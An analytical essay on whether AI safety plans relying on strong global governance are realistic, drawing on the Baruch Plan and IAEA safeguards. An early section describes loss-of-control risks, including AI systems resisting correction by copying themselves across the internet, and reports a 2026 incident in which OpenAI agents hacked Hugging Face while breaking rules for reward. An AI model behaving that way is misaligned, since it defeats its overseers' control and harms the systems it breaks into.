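# How Realistic Are AI Safety Plans That Presuppose Strong Global Governance?

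## What strong global governance means and why AI safety plans call for it

Global governance is the set of rules and organisations through which states manage problems that none of them can manage alone, from air traffic to epidemics. Most of it is weak. States talk, publish advice and sign agreements that they can leave or ignore with few consequences. Strong global governance, which is rarer, means international rules on a technology that bind the major powers, with inspectors to check compliance and somebody to enforce the rules against violators. Many proposals for reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need something like it. It does not yet exist for AI, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

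Calls for strong global governance of AI multiplied in September 2026. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act before another warning shot. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent legal work on international regulation. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), issued on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, welcomed world leaders' support at the UN for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions as well. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) appealed to history, and argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. It is unclear whether the world could do so again, and soon enough.

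### Four powers

An international body can have four separate powers: to make rules that bind its members, to inspect members for compliance, to punish those that break the rules, and to do all this without any state having a veto. A body with the first three already provides strong global governance, at least over states that lack a veto. A body is supranational if its decisions bind member states even when a member objects. The veto is important for AI because the states most likely to have one are also the most able to build dangerous AI.

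Familiar organisations sit at very different points on this scale:

| Body | Binding rules | Inspection | Punishment | Free of national vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 (discussion forum) | No | No | No | No |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, IPCC (expert assessment) | No | No | No | No |
| International Civil Aviation Organization, ICAO (technical standards) | Yes, but a state can opt out of a standard | Audits | Mostly left to states | Partly |
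| International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA (inspectorate) | Yes, for states with an inspection agreement | Yes | Mostly left to the UN Security Council | Partly: its board votes |
| UN Security Council (enforcement) | Yes | Only through special missions | Sanctions and force | No: five states hold a veto |
| European Union (supranational authority) | Yes, in its fields | Yes, in some fields | Fines | Yes in many fields, not in defence |

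No worldwide body has a yes in every column. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have come close for atomic energy, but it failed. AI proposals borrow from several rows. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that some scholars take ICAO, the IPCC and the IAEA as models, while others expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, each with its own inspectorate, as the strongest precedents for binding rules. That is fair for inspection, but enforcement is weaker. The IAEA can report a state that cheats, but serious punishment then depends on the UN Security Council, where any of five states can veto it.

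### What the rules would have to control

The usual target is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their behaviour comes from training, an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical settings until the model performs well, rather than from instructions written by hand. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the resulting models are opaque even to their makers, who cannot say with any certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training.

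Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a thousand of them running at half that speed would need about three months to train the model. A stock of different chips is often measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

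Would-be regulators focus on compute because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. But compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. If that trend held for five years, matching a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²¹.

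Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026, the US government has used "super intelligence" much more broadly, for all AI.) Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, comes before it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The time between the two might be short, since AI that can do AI research can help build its successor. Rendall et al. see early stages of this in the coding agents that AI engineers already rely on.

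These authors worry most about loss of control. A system might pursue goals its makers never intended and become capable enough to resist correction, for instance by spreading copies of itself through the internet. Rendall and colleagues see a small-scale warning in the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They cite it as evidence that AIs already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident shows rule-breaking by systems well short of superintelligence, and how far it extrapolates to more capable systems is disputed.

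Misuse is easier to picture. Someone could use AI to design a novel pathogen or run large-scale cyberattacks, and the harm from either would cross borders. The race between developers makes both dangers worse, because building AGI without regard for safety is quicker than building it safely. Rendall and colleagues add the older arms-race fears that a rival will overtake you or that the race will end in war. Judging by China's public conduct, they also doubt that it is racing to superintelligence at all. If they are right, part of the race exists only in American accounts of it, and acting on those accounts could make it real.

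### Why restraint by some is not enough

If any one developer could cause a global catastrophe, the world is only as safe as its least careful developer, and caution by the others can only delay the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pause by the United States and China together, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

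Arithmetic also shows why restraint by only some developers may not be enough. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of taking the fatal step, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With twenty developers and a 5 per cent chance each, that comes to 64 per cent. If half of them renounce the technology completely, the chance is still 40 per cent. When developers share the same goals but judge the risk differently, the most optimistic one is the most likely to act, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". Real developers do not act independently, and few can afford to build a frontier model, so these numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast. Incentives add to the problem, since a free rider (a state or company that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself) gains ground on everyone who holds back.

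The argument depends on its opening supposition. If defences could absorb the worst that one careless developer might do, national regulation and ordinary diplomacy might be enough. Some of the writers whom Rendall and colleagues survey would rather steer AI towards forms that favour defenders. Scher and colleagues respond that at least one offensive technology will probably be too cheap and too hard to stop for defences to be enough, and they name biological weapons as a candidate. This question is unsettled, and it is probably the largest disagreement between people who think AI needs a global authority and people who don't.

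### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to any technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and he thinks we were lucky that it does.

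His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from carrying out an illegal act.
2. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
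3. Motives vary widely. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

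A black ball can cause catastrophe in four ways. It can let small groups cause mass destruction (Type-1). It can give powerful actors a reason to do enormous harm (Type-2a), or give millions of people a reason to do slight harm that adds up (Type-2b). Or it can carry a hidden risk that leads to an accident nobody foresaw (Type-0). Bostrom classifies the race to superintelligence as Type-2a, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

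He sees limited promise in halting technology or changing human motives, so the remaining remedies are very effective policing within states and strong global governance between them. He defines strong global governance by its result, robust cooperation even where states have strong incentives to defect, and says little about its institutions. A single superpower able to impose its will would therefore satisfy his definition.

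Waiting until the danger is plain could leave too little time, because negotiating an agreement and building its institutions can take decades, while protection could be needed soon after the danger is seen. Bostrom cites as evidence the Cold War, in which both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible but still achieved only limited disarmament.

The main objection to strong global governance is that it could become a tyranny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces this worry to Kant. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people could no longer escape a bad government by emigrating. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a world constitution could last for an extremely long time, because it would have no competing states and AI could help entrench it. Hobson and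 Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, think Bostrom's reasoning leads to planetary surveillance, and fear that security for "humanity" would in practice mean rule by a global security elite. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarian rule produces people who want to destroy civilisation, but his main example is a character in a novel, so this is more a conjecture than a finding. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts the premise that technology is making the world more vulnerable.

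Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that a captured world government "could be game over for political progress", and he does not judge whether world government would be good on balance. Scher and colleagues argue that, for AI in particular, the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

How strong the objection is depends partly on hardware. As long as frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can monitor data centres and leave homes alone, unlike in the world Bostrom describes, where everyone wears a camera around their neck. If algorithms keep improving, ordinary computers eventually become dangerous too, as Scher and colleagues admit. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try. This danger is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips.

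### Stated and unstated dependence

Some plans are explicit about needing international institutions. For example, Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. They write that it must cover all countries and that the political will for it is missing, so a reader knows what would have to exist for the plan to work.

Other plans depend on strong global governance without saying so. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States race to stay ahead and spend part of its lead on safety. As Rendall and colleagues recount, this seemingly national plan ends with Washington overseeing the construction of an international safety regime, and it is not clear how this was to work. The regime is the hardest institution in the plan to build, yet it comes last and nobody is assigned to build it. Aschenbrenner seems to have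 assumed that China would not strike first, and that it would then either accept American terms or be defeated with acceptable losses.

Strong global governance may be necessary even if one company builds advanced AI safely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines an American firm that solves the technical safety problems by itself and builds a superhuman system. The next task is then to set up a global monitoring regime, which still takes trust, political support and time. Verification researchers wrote the paper and could be expected to see a need for verification, but the argument applies for anyone who thinks a second, careless developer could undo the first one's work.

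### Four questions for every case

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre reviewed past attempts to limit weapons and found that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. Their factors and Bostrom's worry about timing lead to four questions.

1. Would the major powers agree? States resist limits on weapons of high military value, however horrible, and agreement gets harder as the number of necessary parties grows. Few states lead in AI, which helps. Its value to them does not.

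2. Could inspectors or spies detect cheating? Formal inspection is not always necessary: the SALT I and SALT II arms treaties relied on each side's own intelligence. For AI, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds the international proposals depending on tools, such as metering built into chips, that do not yet exist at the standard required.

3. Would anyone stop violators? Lamberth and Scharre conclude that the legal status of an agreement matters little and that fear of retaliation in kind does most of the work. Retaliation deters less if the cheat can win outright before others respond, so much depends on breakout time, meaning how long a state that abandons an agreement needs to obtain the forbidden capability.

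4. Could it work in time? An authority that arrives after the dangerous system does not prevent it. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research ran from 2028 to 2033.

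## The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, 1944 to 1949

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of June 1946 to put all dangerous work on atomic energy under an international authority and to punish violators, with no state able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) for lessons about new technologies such as AI. They chose it because influential people in the only state with a new weapon seriously considered giving up their monopoly, which rarely happens.

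Zaidi and Dafoe name the interwar plans for international control of aviation as the next best analogy. Aircraft had both civilian and military uses. An airliner could carry bombs, so a ban on bombers would have left any state with a large airline able to improvise an air force. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, France proposed putting civil air transport under international control and reserving the heaviest bombers for the League of Nations. Germany walked out the following year and the conference produced no treaty. But the idea that an international body has to run machinery used for both peace and war returned after Hiroshima.

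### From Bohr's appeals to the Bush plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the problem of international control before there was a working bomb. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. His memorandum for Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but gave no details about inspection, stages or existing plants. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impact, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he mainly made the president wonder whether he was a security risk.

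In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and his colleague James Conant warned the Secretary of War that the country's lead would be short. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives their estimate as three or four years. The lead lasted almost five. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, usually predicted twenty years, and officials in Washington mostly believed him.

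Bush's fuller plan of November 1945 was the first to divide the process into stages. A UN agency would begin by spreading scientific information. UN inspectors would then start work while states gradually exchanged what they knew about raw materials and facilities. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. State Department officials loosened the plan so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes took that version to Moscow in December, having found that the bomb was not helping him in other negotiations with the Soviets. Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

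### How the Atomic Development Authority would have worked

Byrnes now needed a policy to put before the commission. A committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, gave the job to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious starting point, a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors.

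The consultants objected that building a reactor and building a bomb require mostly the same steps. If states could lawfully mine uranium and make fissile material, an inspector would have to establish what they meant to do with it. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a type of factory that enriches uranium. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, perhaps even students. Few able scientists would want such a job. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the field, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

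So the consultants proposed to change what was illegal. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own and run everything intrinsically dangerous, and states and companies could do the rest under licence:

| Only the Authority | States and companies, under licence |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
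| Making and extracting plutonium | Power reactors running on treated fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Most other research |

Under this arrangement, any secret uranium mine would be a violation, so its discovery would be a danger signal without anyone having to prove a motive. The Authority would lease fuel to licensed reactors instead of selling it, which would give its staff a right of entry. They would visit as engineers to offer advice, and inspect the reactors at the same time. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, they could take their evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the state to let them in. The Authority would also do its own weapons research so that it would be the first to know when there was a change in which activities were dangerous.

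The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in, and the consultants expected any UN guard to be little more than a token. They relied instead on spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one state seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning and would leave the aggressor with no great lead.

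This had a drawback, which Bernard Baruch later described in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized one of the Authority's plants might need twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants would therefore have balanced the powers but also shortened the breakout time of every host that had no plant before.

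Two of the scheme's technical assumptions were also wrong. The consultants relied on "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. They admitted that a capable state could reverse this, and other scientists attacked the idea within weeks of publication. The consultants also assumed that uranium was scarce enough for one body to control. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, concludes that control of the mines was no longer workable. Even if states had signed an agreement, they would have needed to rebuild it within about ten years.

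### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. In his speech of 14 June 1946 he kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could veto. He also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he moved mining and refining back towards private industry and that the punishments could have included atomic attack.

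Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Gromyko (1946), replied with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, which proposed to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. States would punish violations under their own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of information and another would monitor compliance, both under the Security Council and subject to the veto. In July, as N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported, Gromyko explained that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. He also told the Americans that they greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

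At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report built on Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission had no veto, but the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had one. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

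### Who would go first

Both governments said that they would accept a world without atomic bombs. They disagreed about the order of the steps, and the order mattered because it determined who would be exposed if the process broke down halfway. The American sequence ran roughly as follows:

| Step | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at the UN | Some secret theory, enough to make sense of the proposals | Little |
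| Authority founded, uranium and thorium surveyed | Most remaining scientific secrets | The location and size of its ore deposits, and access for foreign surveyors |
| Authority takes over mines and plants | Production know-how, then its plants | Its mines and any plants it has built |
| Controls fully working | Bomb-making and existing bombs | Little more |

If the United States had withdrawn after the survey, it would still have had its bombs, its factories and the people who ran them. It would have given away some theory, but Acheson's committee thought the first disclosures would save a well-equipped rival at most one year in five. In exchange, it would have learned how much uranium the Soviet Union had and where. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could abort the process partway through and lose very little.

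The survey was meant to be worldwide, so it would have covered American deposits too, but a state that already has bombs loses little when others learn about its ore. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium. The United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. A map of mines and laboratories would also have helped anyone planning to bomb them.

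Baruch was only partly responsible for this. Barnard and colleagues had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first task, reasonably arguing that nothing else could work without it. They also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position", which was exactly what worried Moscow. They left the timetable to the negotiators, and thought it would affect whether other countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked.

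Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone had shown that inspection could find a secret Soviet programme. American troops were leaving Europe quickly, and many in Washington saw the bomb as the main counterweight to the Soviet army. If the Soviet Union had then cheated or left the agreement, the Americans would have had to start making bombs again without knowing how far behind they were.

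A compromise would have required the two sides to exchange small concessions of similar value, which were hard to find. The United States could dismantle its weapons one at a time and rebuild them if necessary, but the Soviet Union would have been giving up secrecy, which it could not regain once foreign geologists had seen its mines. Inspection thorough enough to satisfy the United States would also have made the Soviet Union easier to attack, an instance of the transparency-security trade-off. Zaidi and Dafoe think a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find if the two sides had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces.

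### The argument over the veto

Baruch spent much of his effort arguing against the great powers' veto. He said that a guilty power could use it to block its own punishment, and that debate could take too long to prevent an atomic attack.

Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch's fight to remove the veto was pointless. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty and seized the Authority's plants, the other powers would be free to act, and a Soviet veto in New York could not stop them if they were willing to go to war. If they were unwilling, a resolution passed without a veto would not give them the will or the armies. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant.

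That seems right for a violation by a great power, which was the case everybody had in mind. It is less clearly right for a small country with a powerful patron, because a Council without vetoes might have imposed sanctions that the patron would otherwise have blocked.

The veto mattered a good deal to the Soviet Union because the United States and its friends dominated the Security Council. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice. Baruch was therefore demanding a major concession from the Soviets that would have gained him little. He had also told the American public that the concession was essential, which left him little room to drop the demand in exchange for something else.

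It is harder to say how much the dispute contributed to the failure. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* treats the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left at the time of the December vote, but OSTI reports that the Soviet Union abstained on the grounds that the proposal did not prohibit the bomb. OSTI's explanation fits better with the quarrel over who should disarm first, and it suggests that dropping the veto clause would not have produced an agreement.

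### Could another offer have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. Without the veto dispute, the quarrel over sequence would have remained. Even if both had been settled, Stalin would still have had to admit foreign inspectors, which he opposed. He had also begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945 and did not seem to fear an arms race.

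American support was also weak. Many officials thought that their atomic monopoly would last for years and give them leverage, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Relations with the Soviet Union had worsened over Eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey, and news of Soviet atomic spies had alarmed the public in February 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking would probably not have been enough, and that success would have required something drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union content to be the junior power.

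The best evidence from the Soviet side comes from Stalin's own papers, some of which the historian David Holloway discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, proposed that the Soviet position include permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved the proposal two days later.

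Holloway reads these cables as showing that Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. It therefore made sense for him to criticise their plan while offering a coherent alternative, whether or not he thought agreement possible or desirable. On this reading, the cables need not mean that a deal was within reach. Holloway also quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that was part of Stalin's reason, his refusal was partly a response to American policy, and the causes of failure were less independent than "overdetermined" implies.

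Bertrand Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser to the French delegation, was more hopeful. Writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), he argued that a Soviet proposal of 1947 closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. If such a treaty had won universal membership at the time, he thought, it would probably have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. He noted that the United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen in mid-1948, too few for it to have hidden a large number. This is a good argument that others could have verified American disarmament, but it is less convincing about the Soviet side. The Soviet bomb programme was already two years old in 1947, and Stalin would have had to stop it or expose it.

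Summerscales recounts that Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and thought Washington should have approached the Soviet leadership directly instead of working through UN committees. Oppenheimer still accepted that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the plan failed. A friendlier version of the same offer in 1946 would very likely have failed too.

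The case for an earlier offer is harder to dismiss. When Bohr made his appeals, neither side had a bomb, Stalin had not yet ordered his crash programme and the two countries were still allies. Most of the evidence that failure was overdetermined comes from after August 1945. But Soviet espionage was already under way in 1944, and an offer from Roosevelt would still have faced Stalin's dislike of foreign inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side. Their conclusion is convincing for the plan that Baruch presented, but for 1944 it is a reasonable guess.

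### Lessons, and the comparison with AI

Zaidi and Dafoe take some encouragement from how far the idea of international control got. A proposal for the UN to own the world's uranium would normally have sounded absurd, but a version of it became American policy within months of Hiroshima. They credit the shock of the bomb and the feeling after the war that ordinary politics had failed. Scientists also helped by drafting the plan and campaigning for it.

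The support was thin, however. Some officials backed international control because it was popular, or because they expected the Soviets to refuse and take the blame. Byrnes had already shut out powerful senators, who then undermined his effort. By mid-1947, even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

Secrecy also did less obvious damage, because almost none of the officials deciding whether to bargain away the American nuclear advantage could measure it. Groves controlled the information, so he could win arguments by telling opponents that they did not know the facts. He was confident of a long monopoly partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss. One military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were.

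Cooperation was risky for both sides, and some people preferred force. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. Zaidi and Dafoe write that no attack came because the public was tired of war, there were few bombs, and planners did not know where the Soviet facilities were. The survey would have revealed those locations.

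They also list the ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology. In 2021 private companies were leading AI development, whereas states had controlled early atomic work. AI research was more open and international, and the technology was already valuable across the economy and had lower barriers to entry. Its dangers were harder to picture, its accidents harder to prevent and its development harder to verify. Its strategic value had no obvious ceiling, while extra nuclear weapons add little once an arsenal can survive a first strike. There had been no recent world war and no AI equivalent of Hiroshima. The great powers' interests were also less directly opposed than in 1946, and they knew more about each other.

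Much of this still holds, including the points about private companies, economic value and the missing ceiling. The point about openness needs the most revision. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not publish the model's size or how it was trained, and such secrecy is now common among leading American developers. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download. Barriers to entry now vary too, since using or adapting a model is cheap but training one at the frontier is still very expensive.

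Relations between the great powers look worse than they did in 2021. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and each government now treats the other's progress as a security problem. The dangers of AI have become a little easier to picture since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but the break-in was much less serious than the destruction of a city and has not had a comparable effect on politics.

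Verification has changed the most in substance. Specialised chips give inspectors something physical to count, much as uranium did for the consultants of 1946, so AI and atomic energy differ less in this respect than Zaidi and Dafoe supposed. But better algorithms could undermine control of chips, much as new deposits ruined the idea of controlling uranium. Built-in metering, like denaturing, is a technical fix that plans depend on before it is ready.

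## Nuclear safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments gave up on international ownership of uranium mines and reactors and settled for a weaker bargain. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most states keep their nuclear industries, promise not to build weapons and accept inspection. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China also keep their weapons, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Almost every country has joined the treaty, and people who propose an atomic-style agency for AI usually have in mind the IAEA, which carries out the treaty's inspections.

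### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments hand over some of their uranium and other fissile material to a new agency, which would supply it to countries for electricity, medicine and farming. That agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was created in 1957, but governments gave it very little material to distribute. Instead, it mainly promoted nuclear technology and carried out inspections, and at first it could inspect only the plants and materials that states agreed to submit.

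The United States and the Soviet Union then drafted most of the NPT together. Inspections had divided them in 1946, but they could agree on them in the 1960s because the inspectors would now go to other countries. Moscow wanted above all to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and China's first nuclear test in 1964 worried both governments. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, more than sixteen years after Eisenhower's speech.

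Under the treaty, members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and provides no inspectors to verify it. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

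Sharing dual-use nuclear technology in exchange for promises carried an obvious risk that recipients would use it to develop weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by agreeing to limit what they would sell. Their arrangement is separate from the treaty but still helps limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

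### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A case that goes all the way has six steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it.
2. Each plant keeps accounts. Its staff take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments and compare the answer with what they find in a physical stocktake. Any difference is "material unaccounted for".
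3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that it is hard to move anything between visits without leaving a trace.
4. Inspectors visit the plant and check its books against the state's reports. As the IAEA Bulletin describes, they also count and weigh items, measure radiation and send small samples to the agency's laboratories.
5. If the state cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's director general takes the matter to a board of 35 governments, which can vote that the state has broken its agreement.
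6. The board refers the case to the UN Security Council. The five states that can veto punishment there are also the five that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

Inspectors plan for deliberate deception. The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the methods they expect, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection.

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 of the 190 states under safeguards had agreements covering all their nuclear material. The other eight are the five recognised nuclear powers, which offer selected plants for inspection, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which accept inspection only of particular items. The International Atomic Energy Agency has roughly 300 inspectors for this work, about as many as Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants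 thought a single enrichment plant would need.

### A worked example

The agency plans inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts, and sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing. The goals below come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) and apply when the agency has not yet concluded that a state has no secret nuclear activities.

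| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium oxide | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

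Suppose a store holds 100 cans of plutonium oxide with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To get a significant quantity, the state has to empty four cans. If inspectors pick n cans at random and measure them, the chance that they miss all four is about (1 − n/100)⁴. Inspectors must therefore measure 44 cans for a 90 per cent chance of detection, which the agency counts as "high", and six cans for a 20 per cent chance, which it counts as "low".

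Inspectors would visit this store every month. But a state that emptied the cans the day after a visit could have its metal parts within three weeks, before the inspectors came back. This assumes the state has already built and rehearsed everything else, as a serious cheat would. If the plutonium were already in metal form, the state would need even less time. Seals and cameras help only if somebody checks them in time, and after that the board and the Security Council still have to act. With low-enriched uranium, other states might have most of a year to respond. Breakout time therefore depends much more on whether a state can enrich uranium or extract plutonium than on how many reactors it has.

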